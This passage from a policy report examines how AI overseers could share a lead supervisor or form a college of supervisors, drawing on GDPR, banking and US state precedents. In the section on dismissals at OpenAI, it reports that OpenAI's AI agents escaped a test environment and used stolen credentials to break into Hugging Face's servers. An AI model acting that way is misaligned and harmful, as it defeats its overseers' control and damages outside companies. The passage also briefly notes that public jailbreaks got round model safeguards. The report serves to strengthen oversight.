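| Early November | Amended prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" it |
| 5 November | METR's two reports | Progress in October about twice as fast as before; the threshold plausibly crossed by July |
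| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met it, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amended prospectus | Anthropic has met it, based on expected models and overall progress |

On 9 and 10 November, Anthropic gave answers that seem opposite. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the system card describes a single model and the prospectus describes where the company expects its research to go.

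Some of the other differences come from definitions. In August, Anthropic estimated how much AI had sped up its research. METR compared the recent rate of improvement on well-specified tasks with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, it attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. Someone could then truthfully say both that progress had doubled and that AI alone had not yet doubled it.

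Estimates also depend on which models are included. Mowshowitz notes that an estimate of about 1.7 in one of Anthropic's system cards rose to about 1.9 once METR included newer internal models. METR was also unsure of its own figure and would not have been surprised by a true value of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the company's policy revisions, so a comparison with Anthropic's previous report, from February, would also have to account for that change.

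Anthropic had a reason to disclose in its prospectus that it had met the threshold, whether or not the news would help sell shares, because companies use a prospectus to warn investors about risks and investors can sue if it leaves out something important. METR's report and results from newer models may also have changed the company's mind. A more suspicious reader could argue that Anthropic played down its speed to a public worried about safety and then advertised it to investors.

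The public record doesn't settle which explanation is right. To help decide, an overseer should ask what Anthropic expected in August and request the forecasts its staff had at the time. Anthropic based its November decision on what it expected from future models, and its policy already took such expectations into account in August. If the August forecasts already showed progress doubling, the public report left out something that mattered. If they didn't, the later date explains the change.

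A common question would have prevented much of this confusion. Overseers could have asked for a central estimate, a range, the baseline period and the share due to AI, all as of a given date, and Anthropic could have used the same figures in every document.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Overseers get much of their information from a developer's employees, so a company can also control what overseers learn through its rules on who may speak to outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

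At the start of October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not disclose the specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

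The three researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

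In a joint letter, the researchers denied communicating improperly with METR or leaking concerns to a news site about the company's ability to monitor its Astra model. They said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access.

These accounts conflict, and outsiders can't decide between them without seeing the messages and the policies that the researchers allegedly broke. OpenAI could have had good grounds, since an employee authorised to talk to an evaluator can still send it something the company is entitled to keep private. OpenAI may also be unable to publish the details of a personnel matter. But OpenAI itself decided what counted as a violation, and the evaluator was investigating one of the company's most embarrassing failures.

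Even if OpenAI's account is correct, other employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions, especially if they don't know which messages led to a dismissal. They might send every answer through lawyers, or answer only the exact question asked. Overseers would then receive more consistent answers that contain less information, and the comparison procedure would not detect the loss.

An evaluator's contract can reduce this risk. The developer could name the employees who may speak for it, define in writing what they may share, and keep a log that both sides can read. The contract could also require the developer to tell the evaluator if it removes a contact during an investigation, and to let the evaluator interview that person. Such a clause would protect employees who followed the rules and give the company clearer evidence against any who broke them.

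The law protects employees less when they speak to private evaluators than when they approach officials. California's SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a serious danger. It does not mention outside evaluators, so an employee who took the same concern to METR would have to rely on the contract or other laws for protection.

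## Choosing a lead supervisor

A lead supervisor questions the developer on behalf of the other overseers. This makes it harder for the developer to give different overseers different answers, and spares it from answering the same question several times. But the other overseers have to trust the lead to ask good questions and act on the answers.

### What a lead does

A lead's work on a new model has five steps:

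1. The other overseers send the lead their questions, the tests they want and the dates by which they need results.
2. The lead merges the requests, removes duplicates and agrees on the wording with the overseers that sent them.
3. It sends the merged list to the developer, arranges access and chases missing answers.
4. It circulates the answers and test results to the other overseers.
5. It drafts a conclusion or decision, and the others comment before it becomes final.

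Suppose five overseers each send 20 questions, of which 12 appear on every list and the other eight on only one. The developer would have to give 100 answers if it replied to each overseer separately, but only 52 if the lead merged the lists. Merging is harder when questions are similar but not identical. If AISI asks how well a model hacks without its safeguards and the AI Office asks how well it hacks as sold, a careless lead might keep only one of the questions.

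Leads also differ in how much they decide. A coordinating lead handles the correspondence, and each overseer then reaches its own conclusion. A deciding lead's conclusion binds the others, which requires a law that covers them all. The United States, Britain and the EU have no common AI law, so a lead across all three could only coordinate. Inside the EU, the Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so the member states do not need to choose a lead for those rules.

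Even a coordinating lead has a lot of influence, because the developer never has to answer a question the lead drops. The other overseers should therefore see the merged list of questions before it goes out and receive the developer's actual replies, since a summary could hide a weak answer.

### Four ways to choose one

The table applies four possible rules to a new model from OpenAI.

| Choose the overseer with | Likely lead | Main advantage | Main weakness |
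|---|---|---|---|
| The developer in its home country | A US federal agency | The company's staff and computers are within its reach | It may favour a company that brings jobs and prestige |
| The greatest expertise | AISI for many dangers, the NSA for hacking | Better tests | AISI can't compel the developer to cooperate |
| The strongest legal powers | The AI Office | It can demand documents and fine the company | Its powers depend on the model reaching the European market |
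| The greatest exposure to harm | Depends on the danger | It suffers from its own mistakes | Exposure is hard to measure |

The home-country rule is popular because it is easy to apply. Exposure is a fairer basis in principle, but overseers would disagree about how to measure it. They could count a model's users, but an attacker could use the model against a country where nobody uses it.

Few overseers have both expertise and legal power. They could divide the work, with AISI leading the testing and the AI Office demanding any documents the developer refuses to supply. AISI would need the developer's permission to pass on confidential results, which is a good reason to agree on the arrangement before testing begins.

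A single lead is also a single point of failure. If AISI had been the lead when the White House asked developers to withhold new models from it in September 2026, all the overseers relying on it would have lost their evidence too.

### ChatGPT and the one-stop shop

The EU has used lead supervisors for personal data since 2018. Under its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the lead for cross-border data processing is the authority in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. People call this the one-stop shop. The national authorities sit on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), whose *Cooperation between authorities* describes the lead as the "sole interlocutor" for a company under investigation.

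The lead investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object with reasons. If none objects, the draft binds them all, including any that never replied. If one does, the lead either revises the draft, giving the others two weeks to consider the new version, or refers the dispute to the Board. The Board normally decides by a two-thirds majority and can overrule the lead. Each authority can still handle purely local cases with the lead's agreement, and in an emergency it can impose measures on its own territory for up to three months.

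When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it had no establishment in the EU, so it had no lead supervisor and every national authority could investigate. On 20 March 2023, a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). OpenAI suspended the service in Italy. On 11 April, the Garante suspended the ban and ordered OpenAI to make changes.

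Several other authorities opened investigations, and the EDPB set up a taskforce to coordinate them. According to the EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce*, its members were to exchange information, coordinate what they told the public and identify issues that needed a common approach. The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT* reported that they also drew up a joint list of questions. Each authority kept its own investigation and powers, but all could ask OpenAI the same questions. AI overseers could do the same without a new law and get much of the benefit of a lead supervisor.

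OpenAI incorporated an Irish company on 24 March 2023, after the fault but before the Italian ban. On 15 February 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised that company as OpenAI's EU establishment and became its lead supervisor. The other authorities sent their files to the Commission, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026).

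The Garante had begun formal proceedings three weeks before Ireland took over, and it continued them. It sent Ireland the documents on continuing infringements but argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended before Ireland took over. In November 2024, it fined OpenAI €15 million for failings that included training its models without an adequate legal basis, and ordered a six-month public information campaign. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) called the penalty the first generative AI fine under the GDPR.

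The Court of Rome annulled the whole order on 18 March 2026. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion that if a company acquires a main establishment during an investigation, the case moves to the new lead supervisor unless an authority has already adopted a final decision. The court rejected the Garante's distinction between finished and continuing infringements because a judge would have to examine the alleged offence just to decide who could investigate it.

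The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations. But three years after the ban, the Italian case had produced neither a fine nor a ruling on OpenAI's conduct.

The court's rule is clear, but it allows a company to change its supervisor until the last day of an investigation. The court made no finding about why OpenAI set up in Ireland, and the company had ordinary reasons to want a European base. Another company could still deliberately use the rule to change supervisors during an investigation. Fixing the lead supervisor on the day a case opens would be just as clear and would remove that temptation, although a company that later gained a lead supervisor would still have to deal with the older national cases.

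### When the lead is slow or lenient

Many technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, partly because of its taxes, so the Irish regulator leads a large share of Europe's biggest cases. ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* noted that OpenAI was following Google, Apple, Meta and TikTok to Ireland. CPO Magazine's *OpenAI Shifts EU Data Privacy Responsibility to Dublin Office* said the regulator has a reputation for leniency, which would give companies another reason to choose Dublin.

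The workload is heavy. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a staff of 295 and funding of €29.12 million, all from the Irish state. In 2025, the Irish regulator received 1,015 requests for assistance from other European regulators, or about four every working day, and concluded 208 cross-border complaints. New cases of all kinds rose by 45% to 16,160, and the regulator concluded 11,734. Even if its whole budget went on cross-border work, Ireland would be spending about six cents on each of the roughly 450 million Europeans the regulator protects.

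Some of the Irish regulator's decisions support the charge of leniency. In its WhatsApp case, it proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Other authorities objected, the Board told it to impose a higher fine, and the final fine, in 2021, was €225 million. Delay is also a problem. In January 2025, the EU's General Court ruled against the regulator over its refusal to investigate part of a complaint about Meta from May 2018. The campaign group noyb says Ireland has collected only 0.6% of its fines, according to PPC Land.

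The collection figure is weak evidence of leniency, because companies have appealed against many of the largest fines and Ireland's regulator can't collect them until the courts confirm them. It has issued €4.04 billion in fines since 2018, including a €530 million fine against TikTok in 2025 that the other authorities agreed to. There is stronger evidence that the regulator is slow, and for AI a slow lead supervisor could be as harmful as a lenient one.

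McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* describes how Ireland's regulator also reviewed OpenAI's assessment of privacy risks before the company launched ChatGPT Agent in the EU. The regulator required Meta and LinkedIn to improve their protections when they trained AI on users' data, but it has not declared either company compliant.

A lenient lead is hard to distinguish from one with easier cases. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014), a study of American banks, found a way to separate the two. A state agency and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, take turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually 12 or 18 months apart. Both agencies apply the same rules and rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

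Which supervisor examines a bank depends largely on the timetable, not on the bank's condition. The researchers could therefore compare supervisors' ratings of the same bank, using examinations from 1996 to 2011, and attribute a consistent difference to the supervisors.

Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and the states partly undid this by upgrading banks more often. Banks also reported lower-quality loans and other assets, higher capital ratios and lower returns when a federal supervisor was in charge. An overseer therefore can't assume that a company would report the same facts to a different lead supervisor.

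The researchers found that where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid government aid. This suggests that the tougher ratings weren't simply too harsh, but the correlations don't prove that leniency caused the failures.

The researchers attributed the difference mainly to the weight supervisors gave the local economy, and partly to supervisors' resources. They found no support for the theory that state supervisors went easy on banks in the hope of working for them later. That matters for Ireland, where noyb criticised the 2025 appointment of a data protection commissioner who had spent nearly eight years at Meta. Even without such a personal connection, a regulator may favour local companies because it worries about jobs and growth. The US government could have the same worry about OpenAI, and the British government could have it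 about Google DeepMind.

AI overseers could rotate the lead and check whether the findings change when the lead does. But the study drew on many banks, whereas there are only a few frontier developers, and their models change between reviews. Overseers might therefore need many years to distinguish a lenient lead from a run of safer models. Each new lead would also have to learn how the company works.

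### A lead chosen by exposure

The EU uses a different rule for the technology companies that its banks and insurers depend on. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets the three European authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets designate a supplier as critical. One of the three then becomes its Lead Overseer.

To choose the lead supervisor, the authorities add up the total assets of the financial firms that use the supplier. The authority responsible for the largest share leads. If a cloud company serves banks with €6 trillion in assets, insurers with €3 trillion and investment firms with €1 trillion, the banking authority leads. The company would have to change its customers to get a friendlier lead, since moving its headquarters wouldn't affect the choice.

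Joint examination teams carry out much of the oversight. Each team combines staff from the European authorities with staff from the national supervisors whose banks and insurers use the supplier, and someone from the Lead Overseer coordinates it. Once the Lead Overseer has adopted its yearly plan for a supplier, national authorities can take measures against that supplier only with the Lead Overseer's agreement. This rule prevents duplicate inspections, and national supervisors still have a place on the team. The suppliers pay for the oversight through fees, so the cost doesn't fall on one country as it does in Ireland.

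The Lead Overseer can demand documents and inspect premises. If a supplier refuses, the Lead Overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. For a supplier with yearly turnover of €36.5 billion, that would be up to €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months.

But the Lead Overseer can't order the supplier to fix the problems it finds. It can only issue recommendations, and the supplier has 60 days to say it will follow them or explain why it won't. As a last resort, national supervisors can make banks and insurers stop using the supplier. AI overseers without power over a developer could use a similar approach, since a government can decide which models its own hospitals and ministries use.

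The authorities' first list, published on 18 November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Bloomberg and SAP, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A frontier developer could join a later list if enough of Europe's financial system came to depend on its models. The first full year of oversight was 2026, so there is too little experience to show whether joint teams find more than separate national inspections would.

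### Which US agency leads

In June 2025, the US Commerce Department named its testing centre, CAISI, as industry's main federal contact for testing commercial AI systems. The executive order of 2 June 2026 then gave the decisive role in early access to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified government systems. The NSA's director decides how capable at hacking an AI system must be for the order's early-access arrangement to apply.

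The order also put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Austin and Barsky (2026), two lawyers, concluded in *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* that the order had moved the NSA and the Treasury into "central oversight roles".

CSIS, a Washington think tank, questioned the choice of the Treasury in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. It objected that the order gave only consulting roles to the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Cyber Director's office, although they hold much of the government's cyber expertise. It also argued that giving the White House chief of staff a role in designating models put politics ahead of technical skill. In Austin and Barsky's summary, however, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure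 Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, set up the clearinghouse with the Treasury, so the cyber agencies may have more influence than CSIS feared.

When a draft leaked in May, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that they saw no clear reason to prefer the Treasury to CISA. They suggested that the choice might reflect the large role Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had played in the White House's AI policy.

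A few weeks before the order, Ball and Frazier (2026) proposed an alternative in *Kicking the Tires*. CAISI would test models two or three weeks before release and pass any serious cyber findings to CISA, which could then use an existing emergency fund to help states, companies and others protect themselves. The plan needed no new law because the leading developers were already giving CAISI their models voluntarily.

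CAISI's small budget is the main objection to making it the lead. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite an observation that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, CAISI would have been testing about six models at once under the 90-day reviews in the leaked draft. The final order's 30-day limit reduces that to about two, which still seems a lot for a centre with $10 million a year.

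The NSA has more money and far more experience of hacking, but it would make a poor lead for other purposes. Its tests are classified, so it can't easily share the results with AISI, the AI Office or state governments. It also breaks into foreign computers itself, which gives it a reason to keep some flaws secret. The order's threshold concerns cyber abilities, so somebody else has to lead on biological weapons and loss of control, and CAISI is the obvious candidate.

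Other officials soon proved able to stop a release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from public access, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls this de facto licensing, though it accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate. Yet another body, the Office of the National Cyber Director, made the request in September to keep models from AISI.

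By the autumn, a developer might have heard from CAISI, the NSA, the Treasury, the Commerce Department's export officials and more than one White House office. Because the government has not published its framework, outsiders can't tell whether any of these bodies has to combine the others' questions or consider their objections. The NSA leads on one important decision, but the United States doesn't appear to have a lead supervisor in the European sense.

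### Safeguards against a bad lead

After several years of trying to fix the one-stop shop, the EU adopted a regulation *laying down additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2025). It applies from 2 April 2027 and adds deadlines to the GDPR's existing procedure. The table shows the main limits under the two laws together.

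| Step in a complex case | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Lead sends the others a summary of the key issues | 3 months after confirming that it is the lead |
| Others comment on the summary | 4 weeks, or 6 if the lead allows |
| Lead and others share new information | 1 week after it becomes available |
| Lead sends its draft decision | 15 months after confirming that it is the lead; 27 in exceptional cases |
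| Others object to the draft | 4 weeks |
| Lead revises the draft or refers the dispute to the Board | 3 months |
| Board checks the objections, then decides | 4 weeks, then up to two and a half months |

The early summary may matter more than the deadlines. Under the GDPR alone, other authorities might not learn until the draft decision that the lead had defined a case too narrowly. Now they can object near the start, and if they and the lead still can't agree on the scope of a complaint-based case, the Board decides.

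A late decision remains valid, so the main consequence of delay is that other authorities can step in. If the lead extends the 15-month limit, another authority can warn that people need protection. If the lead then misses the extended deadline, that authority can impose a temporary measure in its own country without proving the matter is urgent. A court can also take missed deadlines into account when someone sues over an unanswered complaint.

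The new rules might not make cases much faster. A disputed case that used every extension would still take about three years. Arthur Cox's *Cross border processing complaints* (2025) warns that cases could still involve long exchanges between authorities with very different views. In a statement on the Austrian Parliament's website, Estonia supported the rules' aim but feared they could complicate proceedings.

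Deadlines for an AI lead would have to be in days, because OpenAI released three models in September 2026 alone. A lead with 30 days to review a model before release could follow this timetable:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Overseers send their questions |
| 3 | Lead circulates the merged list, and the others have a day to restore any question it dropped |
| 4 | Lead sends the list to the developer and from then on circulates each answer within a day |
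| 20 | Lead circulates its draft conclusions |
| 24 | Objections are due, with reasons |
| 30 | Lead publishes its conclusions and any objections it did not accept |

If the lead misses day 20, the others should receive the whole file and be free to question the developer themselves. An overseer that doesn't object within the four days allowed should still be able to disagree later. The GDPR treats silence as agreement, but that would be too harsh with so little time.

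Each overseer also needs to keep its emergency powers. Italy was able to act within ten days of the ChatGPT fault partly because it did not have to wait for a lead supervisor. An AI overseer that finds an immediate danger should be able to use its own powers at once and tell the others the same day. Limiting emergency measures to, say, 14 days would give the group time to examine the evidence without letting one overseer block a model indefinitely.

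A lead supervisor under one law does not prevent investigations under another. In early 2026, the Irish regulator opened a GDPR inquiry into sexualised images made with Grok, the AI tool on the social network X. The Law Society Gazette's *DPC launches probe into X's Grok images* (2026) reports that the European Commission had begun investigating Grok under the Digital Services Act the month before. An agreement on an AI lead should therefore list the laws and subjects it covers, so that the developer does not expect a single investigation when it may face two.

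Overseers should also fix the lead when a model enters review, so a company that moves its headquarters gets a new lead only for its next model. At the same time, they should name a deputy who can take over the file and continue the tests if a government cuts off the lead's access.

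## Running a college of supervisors

A college of supervisors is a standing group of the overseers of one company. Its members share information and plan their work together, and some colleges also make joint decisions, but each member keeps its own legal powers. In a college, every member can question the evidence before anyone reaches a conclusion, which may not be possible under a lead supervisor. But a college requires more meetings than a lead supervisor does, and its members have to trust one another with the company's secrets. Bank supervisors have used colleges for decades, so their experience is the best guide to whether one would work for AI.

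### How a banking college works

An international bank usually has a parent company in one country and subsidiaries or branches in others. The home supervisor oversees the whole group and runs the college, while host supervisors oversee the parts in their own countries. Under the Basel Committee's *Principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2014), the international standard, the home supervisor chooses the members, circulates papers before meetings and coordinates requests to the bank so that members don't ask for the same information twice.

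The Committee warns that members may share less as a college grows, so the home supervisor has to balance size against openness. One solution is a small core college for the supervisors of the bank's most important parts and a wider "universal" college for the others. The core college might see the bank's plans for surviving a shortage of cash, while the universal college hears about the bank's main risks.

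The EU requires colleges for its cross-border banks. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/791*, the supervisors of EU subsidiaries and significant branches are full members. A supervisor from outside the EU can attend only as an observer, and only if its secrecy rules are at least as strict as the EU's. The home supervisor can limit observers to the agenda items that concern them.

An EU college then works through a yearly cycle:

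1. The members keep a written agreement on what they exchange, how they protect it, who speaks to the bank, when papers are due and what happens if a member leaves.
2. They draw up an examination programme, which lists each inspection, its dates and the supervisor responsible. They also discuss whether one member could do a task for another, though nobody has to agree.
3. Each supervisor assesses the risks in its part of the bank, and the home supervisor combines the results into a report on the whole group.
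4. Within four months of that report, the members try to agree on how much capital the group and each subsidiary need. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.
5. If they can't agree, any of them can refer the dispute to the European Banking Authority (EBA) before the four months end. The EBA has a month to decide, and the members must follow its decision.

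If nobody refers the dispute, the home supervisor decides for the group and each host decides for its own subsidiary. Each must give written reasons and consider the others' objections. Colleges outside the EU usually have no such power, and the Basel Committee describes them as places to share information and plan work.

### How well the European colleges work

The EBA's *Supervisory Convergence* (2026) lists 47 colleges in 2025. Forty-five covered banking groups based in the European Economic Area, such as Deutsche Bank, Santander and Klarna, and the other two covered Bank of China and Citibank's European business. The EBA followed six colleges closely and attended nine of their meetings. Five dealt with risk assessments, three with crisis recovery plans, and one with joint decisions on capital and liquidity.

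The EBA rated cooperation in the six colleges as good overall. Members generally shared early signs of trouble, such as worsening loans, and most of the colleges let members question the bank's representatives directly. But home supervisors sometimes did most of the sharing and challenging while the hosts stayed passive. Some members received documents only shortly before a meeting. Discussions still mostly covered the bank one subsidiary at a time, which can hide a danger to the whole group. Some colleges settled parts of their joint decisions in writing, with little discussion of the proposed figures when they met.

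These six colleges may be worse than average, since the EBA chose them partly because they had room to improve. Their weaknesses are still a useful warning, because they persist despite binding rules, a permanent monitor and years of practice.

No supervisor asked the EBA to mediate in 2025. The members may have resolved their differences themselves, but there would also be no disputes to refer if host supervisors never challenged the home supervisor. The EBA's other findings suggest that passivity partly explains the lack of requests.

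Europe's separate colleges for preventing money laundering have a similar problem. The EBA (2025) found that they exchanged information well but had not yet coordinated their responses to problems affecting several parts of a group.

### BCCI and Fortis

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) opened in 1972 and spread to about 70 countries. Its holding company and one of its two main banks were in Luxembourg, the other main bank was in the Cayman Islands, and it ran much of its business from London. Until 1987, a different accounting firm audited each bank. Luxembourg's supervisor was nominally responsible for the group, which did nearly all its business elsewhere, and no supervisor had a complete view of the group.

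Supervisors from several countries formed a college to oversee BCCI in the late 1980s. The college let them compare what they knew, but they still relied heavily on accounts that the bank had falsified, and none of them took charge of the whole group. In July 1991, after auditors reported massive fraud to the Bank of England, supervisors in several countries shut the bank down.

The Basel Committee responded in 1992 with minimum standards that require a capable home supervisor for every international banking group. It now also advises that a bank should not operate in a country where it can't send its parent the information needed to manage the group's risks.

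Frontier developers are less scattered across countries than BCCI was, and most have an obvious home government. The closer parallel is that BCCI's college depended on the company's own figures. If a developer gave every member of an AI college the same misleading test results, their meetings would only make them more confident in a false conclusion, so at least one member needs enough access to check the results.

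When Fortis, a large Belgian-Dutch financial group, ran short of cash in September 2008, the Belgian, Dutch and Luxembourg governments agreed to put in €11.2 billion, with each investing in the bank in its own country. The plan failed within days. The Dutch government bought the Dutch businesses for €16.8 billion, and Belgium took over the rest of the bank and sold most of it to BNP Paribas. The supervisors knew one another well and had cooperated for years, but in the crisis each country protected its own depositors and taxpayers.

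Current EU rules require colleges to prepare for such emergencies. Members agree in advance on procedures and on the minimum information to exchange, including the cause of the problem, what each supervisor has done and the bank's latest financial position. They also coordinate their public statements. These rules would help supervisors act faster, but they can't make one country pay for another's losses.

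An AI emergency could divide governments in the same way. If a new model found serious flaws in software that everyone uses, each government would want to repair its own systems first. The White House gave that reason in September 2026 when it asked developers to withhold new models from AISI.

### One Company, One Exam

State regulators in the United States have a more encouraging record with money transfer companies such as Western Union and PayPal. These companies need a licence in almost every state where they operate, and each state used to examine them separately. After a pilot, the regulators' association, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), announced a national programme in *State Regulators Roll Out One Company, One Exam for Nationwide Payments Firms* (2020). The programme covered 78 companies that operated in at least 40 states and together moved more than $1 trillion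 a year.

One state leads each examination, using a team of examiners from several other states. According to CSBS's *Annual Report 2025*, a state can join the examination, accept the results in full, or use the results and add a few requirements of its own. In the pilot, five states examined one national company and 12 others accepted their report.

*MSB One Company, One Exam*, a slide presentation on the programme, gives the share of redundant examinations for each year from 2016 to 2021. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from CSBS's annual reports and cover companies in at least 40 states.

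| Year | Redundant examinations |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 48% |
| 2017 | 43% |
| 2018 | 45% |
| 2019 | 40% |
| 2020 | 32% |
| 2021 | 7% |
| 2024 | 5% |
| 2025 | 5% |

The share was already falling before the programme's first full year in 2021, but the drop from 32% to 7% that year is too large for the trend alone to explain. By mid-November 2021, states had agreed to accept 235 reports instead of doing their own examinations. The average team that year came from four states.

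The programme has lasted, but its latest figures need some caution. CSBS's *Annual Report 2024* and its report for 2025 both give 85 joint examinations and a 5% redundancy rate, so CSBS may have repeated the earlier year's numbers. CSBS is also reporting on its own programme. The figures show that states stopped repeating one another's work, but not whether joint teams catch more problems than separate examiners did. A joint team can include specialists in computer security and money laundering whom a small state couldn't afford. But if the team misses something, fewer examiners will come later to find it.

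Joint teams can also be too big. In CSBS's *Networked Supervision “Makes Us All Better”*, a Nebraska regulator recalls that an early joint examination of a mortgage company involved so many examiners that "we bit off a little more than we could chew."

The states have several advantages that AI overseers lack. They all license the companies and can compel them to cooperate. By the end of 2025, 27 states had enacted the same model act on money transfers. Examiners can read one another's work in a shared computer system. CSBS also reviews the state agencies it accredits every five years, which gives other states some reason to trust them.

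In AI, the best candidates for a similar programme are California, New York and Illinois. Because their laws are so alike, one state could lead the review of a developer's safety framework and the other two could join or accept the results. The review would examine paperwork rather than the model. National governments that want to test models together have much less in common.

### Joint testing by Britain and the United States

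In late 2024, AISI and the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They published joint reports that November and December. They tested both models' abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and also tested Sonnet's safeguards.

The institutes described their tests of Sonnet as "separate but complementary". They combined their results in one report and shared their findings with Anthropic before release. Both found, for example, that publicly known jailbreaks could usually get round the safeguards they tested. Because each institute used its own methods, their agreement was better evidence than one test would have been.

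This was already close to a small college. The two governments examined a named developer's confidential model, using a common list of subjects. But each exercise covered only one model, and the reports did not recommend whether the company should release it. The published work also did not establish a permanent group to keep studying the developer between releases, follow up on its repairs or settle disagreements. The AI Office took no part, and at the time it had no power to demand documents from developers.

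The British and American governments both still test unreleased models in 2026, but it is unclear whether they test them together. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra names AISI among the outside testers but no American government body. The two governments do not appear to have published a joint report on an unreleased model in 2026. They may still coordinate privately, especially on hacking, where the American tests are classified. Without published evidence, outsiders shouldn't assume that the 2024 arrangement continues.

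### The International Network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has more members but shares less sensitive material. It launched in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They adopted the current name in December 2025.

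The Network's first exercise tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. The American, British and Singaporean institutes compared how they measured its general knowledge, command of languages and tendency to invent facts about a text it had been given. Singapore led the second exercise, in which members tested published models from Mistral and Google in ten languages, each contributing its knowledge of particular languages. The third, in 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking.

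The members shared test questions, methods and results, and ran many of the tests themselves. This helps them find out why two competent laboratories get different scores for the same model, and the Network has since published guidance on making results comparable. But they did this to improve the tests, not to supervise Meta, Mistral or Google.

| | EU banking college | British-American tests, 2024 | Network exercises |
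|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One banking group, year after year | One unreleased model at a time | Testing methods, tried out on selected models |
| Confidential material | Supervisors' findings and the bank's plans | Access before release | Not needed for downloadable models |
| Division of work | Yearly programme | Separate tests of agreed subjects | Members lead different parts |
| Joint decision | Capital and liquidity | None | None |

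To become a true college, the Network would need to choose a developer, sign an agreement protecting the developer's secrets and decide what the members would do with a bad result. Ten governments may be too many for that, given the Basel Committee's warning about size. The Network is better placed to supply a small college with methods and specialists who speak the right languages.

### A college for OpenAI

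A college for OpenAI could start with a core of CAISI, AISI and the AI Office. CAISI would chair it as the home government's testing body, with AISI as deputy. The AI Office would contribute its power to demand documents. To stay in the core, a member would have to either test each major model or review the developer's documents in depth. It would also have to meet common standards of secrecy.

The wider group could include ENISA, the state offices that receive incident reports, and institutes from other Network countries. The NSA could attend when the core group discusses hacking. Private evaluators such as METR could attend to explain their findings, if their contracts allow it.

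| Evidence | Core group | Wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan | Each test, its dates and who runs it | Subjects and dates |
| Test results | Full results, including unsuccessful tests | Summary, with the model version and safeguards |
| Safety framework | Unredacted | Redacted |
| Serious incidents | Full report and every update | Same-day warning, then a summary |
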